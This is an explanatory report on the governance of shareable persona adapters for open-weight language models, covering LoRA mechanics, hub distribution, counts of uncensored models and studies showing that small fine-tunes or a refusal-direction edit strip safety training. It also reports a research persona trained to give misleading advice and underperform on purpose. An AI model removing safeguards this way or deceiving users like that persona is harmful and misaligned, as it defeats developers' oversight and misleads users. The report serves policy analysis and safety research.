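# Governance risks of user-shareable persona adapters for open language models

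## What is a persona adapter, and what does sharing one involve?

A persona adapter is a small file that changes how a language model writes, so that the model answers as a particular character, such as a sarcastic assistant, a noir detective or a penguin. It works only when attached to a much larger model that anyone can download, and users run the two together on their own machines. Hobbyists and researchers make these files, publish them and build on each other's. The same technique can also remove a model's trained refusals.

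A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Some developers, including Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma), publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers, and users can only send messages to the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on discharge letters, for example. Developers use much the same method for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. What the model learns from safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and no separate mechanism stops someone who has the weights from training them further. An adapter's base model is the model it attaches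 to. In most of the examples below, the base model has already had its developer's chat and safety training.

### How LoRA works

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight and so produces a complete new model each time. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, that meant a separate 350-gigabyte copy for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which most persona adapters now use. A model's weights form large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix as it is and adds a correction built from two much thinner ones:

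W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is a weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns, and W' is the matrix that the model uses when the adapter is on. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. The constant α and the rank r together set the strength of the correction. Training leaves W unchanged. It starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before, and then adjusts A and B until the model's answers resemble the examples.

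A rank-r adapter for a d by k matrix has r times (d + k) parameters, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also sets out. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models that run on a single graphics card, has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 parameters each, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78% as many as the original matrix.

Although the adapter file is small, it can change every one of the 16.8 million weights, because the product BA is again a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. It cannot change them independently, because all the changes must be built from at most 16 underlying patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs few such patterns, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for tasks such as writing database queries and summarising conversations, even though the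 matrices had a full rank of 12,288. A character may need a higher rank than these tasks did, and makers of persona adapters tend to choose one.

Makers can shrink the file further by leaving most of a model's matrices uncorrected. With rank 4 and corrections to only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the GPT-3 file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then took about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The proportions are similar for a recent role-play adapter, *LoreWeaver RP v1*. Its 55.1-megabyte file holds 13,762,560 parameters, roughly 0.04% of the about 36 billion in the model it attaches to.

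An adapter works by adding a correction to the model's weights, so people can adjust it with arithmetic. Doubling α, for example, doubles the correction. *Persona Cartography* scales, inverts and combines personality adapters in this way.

### Prompt, adapter, merged model, package

People use "persona" for at least four kinds of thing, and a rule written for one may not cover the others.

A persona prompt, or character card, is text. In SillyTavern, a program for role-play with language models, the user fills in a name, a description, a personality and a scenario, and the program sends all four to the model with every request. According to SillyTavern's *Character Design*, the program sends the character's opening message only once and drops the sample dialogues as the chat grows. A card of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) takes up about half of what a model with a 2,048-token limit can process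 at once. Users often trade cards as pictures, since the common format stores the text inside the character's portrait, as Luker's *Character Card Basics* explains. Research systems also use text cards, but without the portrait; in *ANIMASK* (2026), the software puts the card, a single block of text, word for word into every prompt of its character.

A card doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting its text removes the character. A card also works on a model that the user cannot download. On the hosted service Character.AI, the company runs the model, and creators fill in a greeting, a tagline, a description and a definition, which they may keep private (*Caught in a Mafia Romance*, 2026).

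A persona adapter stores a character in a correction to the model's weights. One hobbyist's measurement suggests that this affects the model differently from a prompt. The hobbyist, who made the Sherlock Holmes adapter *gemma 4 e4b it holmes r1*, compared the model's internal activity when a prompt asked for Holmes and when the adapter supplied him. The two patterns pointed in rather different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.34, where 1 would mean the same direction. Repeated measurements of the same pattern agreed at about 0.99, so noise does not explain the gap. The comparison covers only one character and does not show which version behaves better.

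Merging produces a third kind of artefact. The adapter's correction is permanently added to the base weights, and the result is saved as a complete model, as large as the original, with no separate adapter. ("Merging" can also mean blending several models into one.) For example, ArliAI trained its role-play model RPMax with LoRA at rank 64, in about a day on two gaming graphics cards, but offers users full weights and compressed copies of them. A count of adapters on the web would therefore miss RPMax.

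A persona package bundles an adapter with other files. In *AdelieAI*, a small open-source project on GitHub, southglory defines a "persona pack" as a folder containing an adapter, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation), background documents for the character to draw on, a manifest and a training recipe. To make a character, a user writes 60 to 120 pairs of dialogue lines and trains an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

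southglory's figures for the rest disagree with one another. Training takes about 80 seconds in one place and 25 to 30 minutes in another. The adapter is about 80, 150 or 165 megabytes, perhaps because some of these figures include other files. The order of magnitude holds either way: the adapter is around one hundredth the size of the full model, and writing the dialogues probably takes longer than the training. southglory is also frank that the system prompt drives the character with or without the adapter, which only tilts the model further towards role-play. So in a package it can be hard to tell which component is responsible for what the character does.

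Some packages contain no adapter. The example in ClawSouls' *Package Spec v0.4* describes a "senior DevOps engineer" for use with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It has fields for author, licence and version. It also covers more than a manner of speaking, because it lists tools that the character may use, including tools to browse the web and run commands.

### How Open Character Training makes a persona

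Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their assistants to have a certain character, but have not published the full method. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open implementation, with code, data and finished adapters. They made eleven personas for each of three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas include sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic, loving and misaligned ones.

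To create a persona, a person first writes a "constitution" of about ten sentences in the character's own voice. The constitution for the humorous persona, for example, includes a line about being unafraid to tease gently. The persona is then trained into a small model through distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution, told to embody it, and asked a long list of questions. The small model answers the same questions without those instructions. Training with a method called direct preference optimisation then pushes the small model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own. The resulting change is stored in a LoRA adapter of rank 64.

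In the last stage, introspection, the partly trained model generates its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long biography, a thousand times each, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues fine-tune the model on these 12,000 transcripts, which supply details of the character that the ten sentences left out. They then combine the adapters from the two stages into a single adapter, which they share on the web.

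To test how well personas persist, Maiya and colleagues asked each one 500 questions with added instructions, worded eight different ways, to drop the persona. A separate classifier then guessed which of the eleven personas had written each answer. Personas set by a system prompt were the easiest to break, and the models often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained adapters held up best on average.

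A second test began each conversation with an answer from the original, untrained model and then had the persona model continue. The classifier's score for recognising the persona in the continuation, where 1 is perfect, was:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

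Qwen comes last in both rows. Interconnects, the newsletter of co-author Nathan Lambert, attributes this to Qwen having a more rigid personality that is harder to train away.

These results cover only models with under 10 billion parameters, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to judge models may introduce bias and circularity. Still, the results show fairly clearly that an app developer who downloads a persona adapter and dislikes one of its traits cannot count on an instruction to switch that trait off. Detaching the adapter file does remove the trait, provided the file is still separate from the model.

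A robust character can also be either good or bad. When Maiya and colleagues asked several Llama personas where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic ones all declined, each in its own style. This single question illustrates how the personas behave but doesn't test their safety. Maiya and colleagues used the same pipeline to make a misaligned persona, with a constitution that tells the model to give misleading advice that sounds helpful. On Llama, this persona lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%, probably because the model had learned to answer wrongly on purpose. They restrict access to its weights. They report no notable loss of ability in the two benign personas they tested, loving and flourishing. That looks slightly generous, because on Qwen both lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, by about seven points.

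### From upload to use

A model hub is a site where users upload, find and download models and adapters. The best known is Hugging Face, where a user called Junhoee shares *Qwen-Megumin*, an adapter for an anime character. The upload's main parts are a weight file of 55.1 megabytes, a configuration file of 644 bytes and a description page of 5.57 kilobytes. The hub also displays Junhoee's account name and the history of changes. These parts can easily become separated on their way to a user.

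**The weight file.** When training ends, the usual software saves and uploads only the weights that training added, as Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes. The dialogues and training script stay on the maker's disk unless the maker chooses to upload them too. Some makers do, and curious-techie's repository for *PersonaLM-Ayanokoji-8B*, another anime persona, includes datasets, scripts and test outputs. But the weight file contains only the numbers in A and B and the labels the software uses to place them. It has no description of the character and no standard place for the maker's name.

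**The configuration file.** This short text file tells the software how to attach the adapter. If it names the base model, the loading software reads the name automatically, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. However, Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* requires only the type of adapter and the layers it modifies, and only recommends naming the base model. The name field also accepts a file path, so an adapter trained from a local folder may point to a folder on its creator's computer. Even a model's name may not identify the exact version, because a developer can update a model without renaming it. A course guide, *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), therefore lists the exact revision of the base model among the critical things to document, along with the chat template, which is the format the model uses for conversations. The revision is blank in the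 sample configurations that Hugging Face prints.

A **model card** is the description page of a model or adapter. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* calls for intended uses, limitations, training data and test results, and provides fields for the licence and the base model. The uploader writes the card, sometimes with help from software. Cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, and an adapter loads without one. Even a careful card may be incomplete. The one for *LoreWeaver RP v1* gives the exact number of parameters but lists the licence as not yet declared.

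**Download and attachment.** A user downloads the adapter and, separately, the base model, and loads the two together. At this stage the user can still undo everything by switching the adapter off, and can also swap it for another or load several at once. The adapter's context has often been lost by this point. Someone who copies the weight and configuration files to a new account, or passes them to a friend, leaves behind the original account name and history, and also the card unless they copy it too.

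Users merge an adapter into its base model because the result is a single set of files that runs a bit faster and needs no special software. Hugging Face warns that after merging and saving, a user can no longer disable the adapter or unmerge the weights. Hu and colleagues point out that one can recover the original weights W by subtracting the adapter's correction BA, but this requires B and A, which a person who downloads only the merged model doesn't have. With an exact copy of the base model, that person could subtract its weights from the merged weights to recover the correction, give or take rounding, but they would have to know which base model to use. If the maker merged two adapters, this would recover only the sum of their corrections, which can't be split back into its parts.

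**Quantisation.** Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. southglory merged the AdelieAI role-play adapter into its 7-billion-parameter base, then quantised the result from 14.5 to 4.36 gigabytes, and it now runs on a laptop without a graphics card. southglory says the role-play style survived. It may have, but rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, so testing the original doesn't fully test the quantised version.

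The person who quantises a model is often a redistributor, who converts and re-uploads models made by others. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to put quantised versions in a separate repository, link them to the original through the base-model field and describe any difference in performance. These steps are only recommended, so a laptop user who wants to know how a file was trained may depend on several different people having filled in their model cards. The file's card has to name the merged model, the merged model's card has to name the adapter, and the adapter's card has to describe the training.

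### Why controls on a server do not reach the user's computer

A company that hosts characters controls every part of the system. When someone chats on Character.AI, the messages pass through the company's servers. The company can screen those messages, block an answer, replace the model or delete the character for everyone at once, without needing the user's cooperation.

When a model runs on a home computer, no such company sees the traffic or can filter it. AdelieAI does all its processing locally, its code contains no calls to any commercial AI service, and it uses the hub only for downloads. If Hugging Face deleted the adapter tomorrow, copies already on people's disks would still work, even without an internet connection. Meta or Alibaba can publish a safer version of a base model, but they cannot recall the old one. The user could install a filter, but could also uninstall it. An operator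 who runs an open-weight model behind a public website can still see and filter the traffic. For the person at home, the only protection that comes with the download is whatever the developer trained into the weights, and an adapter changes those weights.

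## How many adapters and modified models are shared, and by whom?

Most of the counts below come from Hugging Face, a public hub, because nobody can count the adapters people keep on their home computers. The counts are better for whole modified models than for adapters, and there are hardly any for persona adapters.

### LoRA adapters on Hugging Face

The largest available count of adapters is 156,438 repositories, where a repository is the hub's folder for one upload. The figure comes from *ServerlessLoRA* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on running many adapters at once, as quoted in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026). The number has probably grown since. The hub held 1.86 million models of all kinds when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected their data for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), and 2.96 million by August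 2026, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. If the number of adapters has grown at the same rate, there are now roughly 250,000, though this estimate may include adapters for image models.

Nearly all of these will be LoRA adapters. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model cards that each named exactly one parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, and 98.4% named LoRA.

Kliukovkin's own census is much smaller but recent, and it involved opening the files. On 24 November 2026, Kliukovkin listed all 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters for one of seven popular base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Of these, 1,246 had no configuration file in the expected place, 207 restricted access, and 7,051 had a valid LoRA configuration. The median rank was 16, while Maiya and colleagues used 64 for their personas.

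Even 7,051 is probably higher than the number of distinct adapters. Ten authors uploaded 32% of the sample, and Kliukovkin did not remove duplicates or successive snapshots from a single training run. Tags also don't reliably show which model an adapter fits. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random, 40 for each of two families of base model, and found that only six worked on the particular model chosen from their family. Most of the others were made for a different base model, often perhaps just another version, and may work well on that model. But 18% of the adapters that loaded contained a correction so close to zero that they would barely change any model.

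None of these studies counts persona or role-play adapters, and such a count may not exist. Counting them automatically would be hard because an adapter's files do not describe the character it plays. Someone would have to read the model cards, and many of these say little. Laufer and colleagues found a card for only 67% of models. Models with a known parent almost always had one, but it was about half as long as the parent's, and about 30% of these cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

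The nearest figure to a count of persona adapters comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study that identified 11,598 uncensored models, 3,446 of which advertised explicit role-play. Most of the models are compressed copies of whole models, not adapters. The search was also for models without safeguards, so it would have missed adapters for harmless personas, such as a polite detective. At best, the figure shows that role-play is a common reason to modify a model.

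### Uncensored models and the applications built on them

The most detailed count of modified models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September. It covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched the hub for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories. The language model GPT-5 then sorted them, rejecting 5,367 as irrelevant and leaving 12,360:

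| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

An original here is a model whose safety behaviour someone has deliberately removed, by further training or by editing the weights. A compressed redistribution is a copy of such a model, usually quantised. Some originals are LoRA adapters, but 10a Labs does not say how many. Lin and colleagues found 492 models in their collection whose descriptions mentioned LoRA or QLoRA, a variant that trains an adapter on a quantised base model. That is a minimum, since no technique was specified for about two thirds of the fine-tuned models. The count also includes models whose makers trained an adapter but published only the merged result, as ArliAI did.

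10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the model's lack of refusals. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all applications, and 76 applications were for explicit role-play.

The 25% figure needs some caution. Lin and colleagues found 229 GitHub applications built on uncensored models. Two security professionals reviewed them by hand, judged only 14 (6%) to be designed for malicious services, and described most of the rest as having benign purposes. All 14 were for explicit role-play or storytelling, whereas 10a Labs' definition of "malicious" centres on hacking and fraud. The gap may partly reflect real change, since 10a Labs' data are more recent, but the two teams also clearly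 define the term differently.

### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers (accounts that remove the refusals) and 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of producers were also redistributors.

Uncensored models come from many producers. Most (61%) published only one, though the 22 busiest accounts made 31% of the originals. Producers mostly work on models small enough to run on a home computer, and 41% of all entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their choices also depend on which base models are available. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed near half since. Most of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's popularity rather than to any preference for Chinese models. That explanation fits Qwen's wider use on Hugging Face, which listed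 151,448 models derived from Qwen by mid-2026, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research.

Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest (36%) describes itself as a team and runs a partly automated conversion service that takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far. The second (11%) selected models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third (4%) belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, of which uncensored ones are a small part. Redistributors take models that are already public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate with producers.

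This division of labour helps a model stay available after the original is removed. A quantised copy is a complete model that works without the original repository. It belongs to a different account and often also exists outside Hugging Face, for example on Ollama, a service that lets users download and run a model with one command. Anyone who wanted to remove the model entirely would have to find every copy and persuade each site to delete it. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they studied had spread from Hugging Face to five other hosting platforms.

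10a Labs concludes that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce supply. That is plausible, but 10a Labs inferred it from the number of copies and did not track individual models after a removal. Originals have 2.4 copies each on average, but the copies are unevenly distributed. One producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other producers' originals average fewer than two. Some originals may have no copies, and deleting one of those would end its public distribution unless someone who had downloaded it uploaded it again.

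The redistributors themselves seem more vulnerable. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with 936 copies. 10a Labs says that further copies of these persist elsewhere, but gives no figures.

None of these studies traces copies of adapters, which are even easier to pass on than whole models.

### What automation did to output

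Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its internals. In November, a free tool made it possible with a single command. According to 10a Labs, uploads made with the tool rose from none in October to 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's original uploads. Total output rose from about 89 original uploads a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About half of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

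The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of the 338 originals a month in early 2026. The other 155 or so a month were made in other ways or had no sign of the method, and they still well exceed the earlier 89 a month.

More uploads did not immediately lead to more applications. New GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, before the tool existed. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions, compared with 14% that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The two match only in timing, though a programmer would plausibly choose a model that is easy to install over one of hundreds of new uploads that nobody has converted yet.

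### Why the counts of uncensored models differ

Lin and colleagues used a different method from 10a Labs and reached a similar total. They observed that the models and datasets linked to a model can reveal what its own card leaves out. One card did not mention whether the model had any safeguards, but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material. Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets and connected them in a graph, with an arrow from each one to whatever people had made from it. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, and also labelled 171 datasets. They then trained a neural network to predict these labels from the descriptions of each entry and its neighbours, and used it to label the rest.

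| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| What counts | Any model without proper safeguards | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed |
| Method | Learning from a graph of related models | Keyword search, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,360, including 178 datasets |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |

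The similar totals are partly a coincidence. Lin and colleagues include older models and base models that never had safety training. The most downloaded entry on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, a base model from the company Mistral. It is not an uncensored model in the sense used here, because nobody removed anything from it. 10a Labs leaves such models out but covers the months after the new tool appeared. Both studies found that most of what is on the hub is compressed copies of only about 3,000 to 4,000 other models.

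Other totals differ more. 10a Labs reports that Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 uncensored models in September 2025. A figure for July 2026 gives about 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, and one catalogue lists over 15,000. Tag counts miss many models because many uploaders don't apply the tag. Lin and colleagues gathered only 1,825 models from an "uncensored" tag and an outside directory combined, then identified more than six times as many. The 2026 total could therefore be much larger than 6,500, and the tag count doesn't show that the number has halved since 2025. A catalogue can grow for years, may list copies alongside originals, and may keep models that the hub has removed. It therefore makes little sense to infer a trend from these numbers. The monthly figures in the 10a Labs study are a better guide to growth because the method stays the same.

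Lin and colleagues compared the accuracy of three methods on their labelled models. Searching descriptions for keywords was right for 74% of the models, asking a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) to judge the descriptions was right for 85%, and using the graph was right for 99%. The last figure probably overstates how well the graph works in general, because the labelled models' descriptions or places in a directory already made their status clear, and models with nearly empty cards are harder to classify.

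Lin and colleagues also put 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The 84 models they had classed as uncensored answered 69% of the requests without refusing, compared with 23% for the other 22. The label reflects a real difference in behaviour, but many "uncensored" models still refuse fairly often.

10a Labs used the two weaker methods, one after the other. Its keyword search returned many irrelevant results, and GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates. The final count excludes these, so 30.3% is not its error rate. 10a Labs did not measure how many irrelevant models GPT-5 accepted or how many relevant ones either step missed, and no person checked the sorting against a hand-labelled sample. GPT-5 is much stronger than Llama 3.3, so it may well have made fewer mistakes than the one in seven that Lin and colleagues observed. But it could only classify models that the keyword search found,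 and short, automatically generated model cards contain little text for keywords to match. Both studies also searched only Hugging Face for models, so their totals exclude models shared only on other hubs or in private groups.

### Which uploads people download

Most uploaded models get few downloads. The best evidence is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 to analyse 2.2 billion downloads of models of every type, including image and speech models. The 2,875 models that ever made the weekly top 200 accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

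Adapter downloads are similarly concentrated. In Kliukovkin's census, the most downloaded 1% of adapters received 30% of downloads over the previous 30 days, and the top 10% received 51%. In the older snapshot of 156,438 repositories, the top 10% received 94.2%, though the two samples differ too much to compare directly. Actual use may be even more concentrated than downloads. Kliukovkin cites one commercial service with over a thousand adapters for a single language model, where the top five received more than 70% of requests.

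The sources of popular models have also changed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals without a listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. The paper connects this change to image generation, where thousands of people began making LoRA adapters for artistic styles after Stable Diffusion was released in 2022. Among the most popular models, those made with LoRA and similar methods accounted for 8.8% of downloads in 2025, compared with 0.7% up to 2022. Many of these will be image adapters, so the figure does not measure interest in personas.

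Intermediaries have also become important for ordinary models. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models into more convenient formats received over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. One of them, which converts models for Apple computers, is also the fourth-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs study, with 3% of the uncensored copies, though less than half of its output is uncensored. Redistributors like these routinely supply ordinary open-weight models, so a rule aimed at them would affect many people who have no interest in removing refusals.

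Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. In these records, Hugging Face counts at most one download per user per model per day. A person may download an adapter and never open it, or download it once and talk to the character daily for a year. The records also omit copies that people pass directly to one another and models that were no longer on the hub when Longpre and colleagues collected the data.

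### Why people share them

None of these studies surveyed makers about their motives, so the evidence is indirect. For many it is probably a hobby. The makers of the Sherlock Holmes adapter and AdelieAI worked on a small scale and wrote up their experiments in detail, and most producers of uncensored models publish only one. Role-play is a large part of the attraction. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models for explicit role-play and 2,369 for explicit storytelling, with some overlap. A model that refuses partway through a violent or sexual scene is poorly suited to writing fiction, so even people with no interest in hacking have a reason to want an uncensored one.

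Researchers share adapters so others can check and extend their work, as Maiya and colleagues did with their eleven personas. Some uploads seem to be by-products of research or testing and not meant for an audience, which would help explain the training snapshots in Kliukovkin's census.

The people who run the busiest accounts may care most about reputation. Hugging Face displays downloads and likes for each model, and a redistributor who answers thousands of requests becomes well known among people who run models at home. 10a Labs does not report that any of the three largest redistributors earns money from redistribution.

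Some website operators earn money from uncensored models that they may have downloaded for free. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on such models. Of these, 37 offered explicit role-play and about 71% charged for credits or subscriptions. The makers of the models sometimes get paid directly too. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a well-known producer to make an uncensored model for its chat service. The company also sells access to a role-play model for $0.50 per million input tokens, compared with $0.20 for its general uncensored model. The commissioned model was also published on Hugging Face, where the usual redistributors made 73 copies of it.

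## How does fine-tuning remove safety training, and can developers prevent it?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove most of its refusals with a small amount of further training, and developers have no reliable way to prevent this. They have had more success keeping particular kinds of dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, but this protects against fewer of the harms that a persona adapter might cause.

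### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text that usually includes chemistry papers, crime novels and reports of software flaws. Pretraining does little to make the model treat a request for a fraudulent email differently from a request for a birthday message. Safety training comes afterwards and uses far less data. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people or other models rate its answers, and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. The model learns to decline requests for fraudulent emails but keeps the knowledge needed to write them.

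Later fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as safety training, in much the same way. Each training example makes the answer it contains a little more likely, so examples of a model complying with harmful requests make the model more likely to comply instead of refusing. The model has very little to learn because it could already write those answers.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how few examples this takes. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Then they put 330 other harmful requests to each model, in eleven categories taken from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 score every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score, 5, was:

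| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama updated the weights only five times. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than just memorising ten bad answers. The Llama figures come from fine-tuning the whole model, so they are not direct evidence about adapters.

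A second experiment by Qi and colleagues is closer to what persona makers do. They trained models on ten dialogues that contained nothing harmful but taught a new identity, an assistant who obeys every instruction. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on Llama. The original models had received the same description of the obedient character as a prompt and still refused, so training a model to adopt a character can override its refusals even when describing that character in a prompt does not. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged any of the ten dialogues, so a person checking an adapter's training data for harmful text could miss a dataset like this.

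OpenAI runs GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own servers and controls how customers fine-tune it, so it could, for example, add its own safety examples to whatever a customer uploads. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with the 100 harmful ones, the share of worst-scoring answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Meta has no equivalent option for Llama, because the person who downloads the weights chooses the training data.

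### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, helps explain why fine-tuning on a handful of examples can make a model answer hundreds of unrelated requests it would otherwise refuse. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. As a model reads a request, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests differed consistently along one direction in this space. When they suppressed activity along this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Refusal therefore seems to depend largely on one signal that many topics share. Someone can also build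 the suppression permanently into the weights, with little effect on the model's other abilities. A change this simple doesn't need a large file, so it is unsurprising that low-rank adapters can remove refusals too.

### Removing refusals with an adapter

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used a LoRA adapter to remove refusals. Their main target was the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and its 70 billion parameters were ten times as many as those of the Llama model that Qi and colleagues used. Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data.

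The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the adapted one refused 5 (0.6%). The loss of refusals spread, somewhat less completely, to copyright infringement, a topic Lermen and colleagues had left out of the training data. The adapted model refused roughly 12 of their 103 questions that invited it to infringe.

The adapted model kept its abilities. Its score went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These scores matter because a model that produced only gibberish would also have a low refusal count. Another result suggests that the unmodified models could already produce the answers. On a second test, the original Llama 2-Chat models refused almost all requests, but Lermen and colleagues reduced this to 35% to 55% with a simple prompt trick and no training.

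Lermen and colleagues did not publish their adapter because they thought people might misuse it. Within a year, the cost of removing safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had fallen below $2.50, and the result would fit in an adapter of under 100 megabytes that works on anyone's copy of the model, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). The small file matters more than the low price, because once one person has trained the adapter, anyone can download and use it without knowing how to train a model.

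### Newer models

These experiments used models that are now old, but there is little sign that developers have since made refusals harder to remove. 10a Labs' monthly counts of newly uncensored models rose sharply into early 2026.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of attacks and defences under the same conditions. The success of an attack depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with the model's size. Some attacks that edit a model's weights had worked on earlier models but had much less effect on modern ones. This doesn't show that refusals have become more durable, because the attacks tested include ones that plant backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) as well as ones that weaken refusals. The paper also found that a defence designed for one stage, such as before fine-tuning,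 rarely worked against attacks at another.

Some of the largest new open-weight models have little safety training to remove, at least for hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For comparison, the evaluators also tested American closed-weight models with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards, as NIST (the US standards agency that houses CAISI) calls them, are typically filters on the company's servers.

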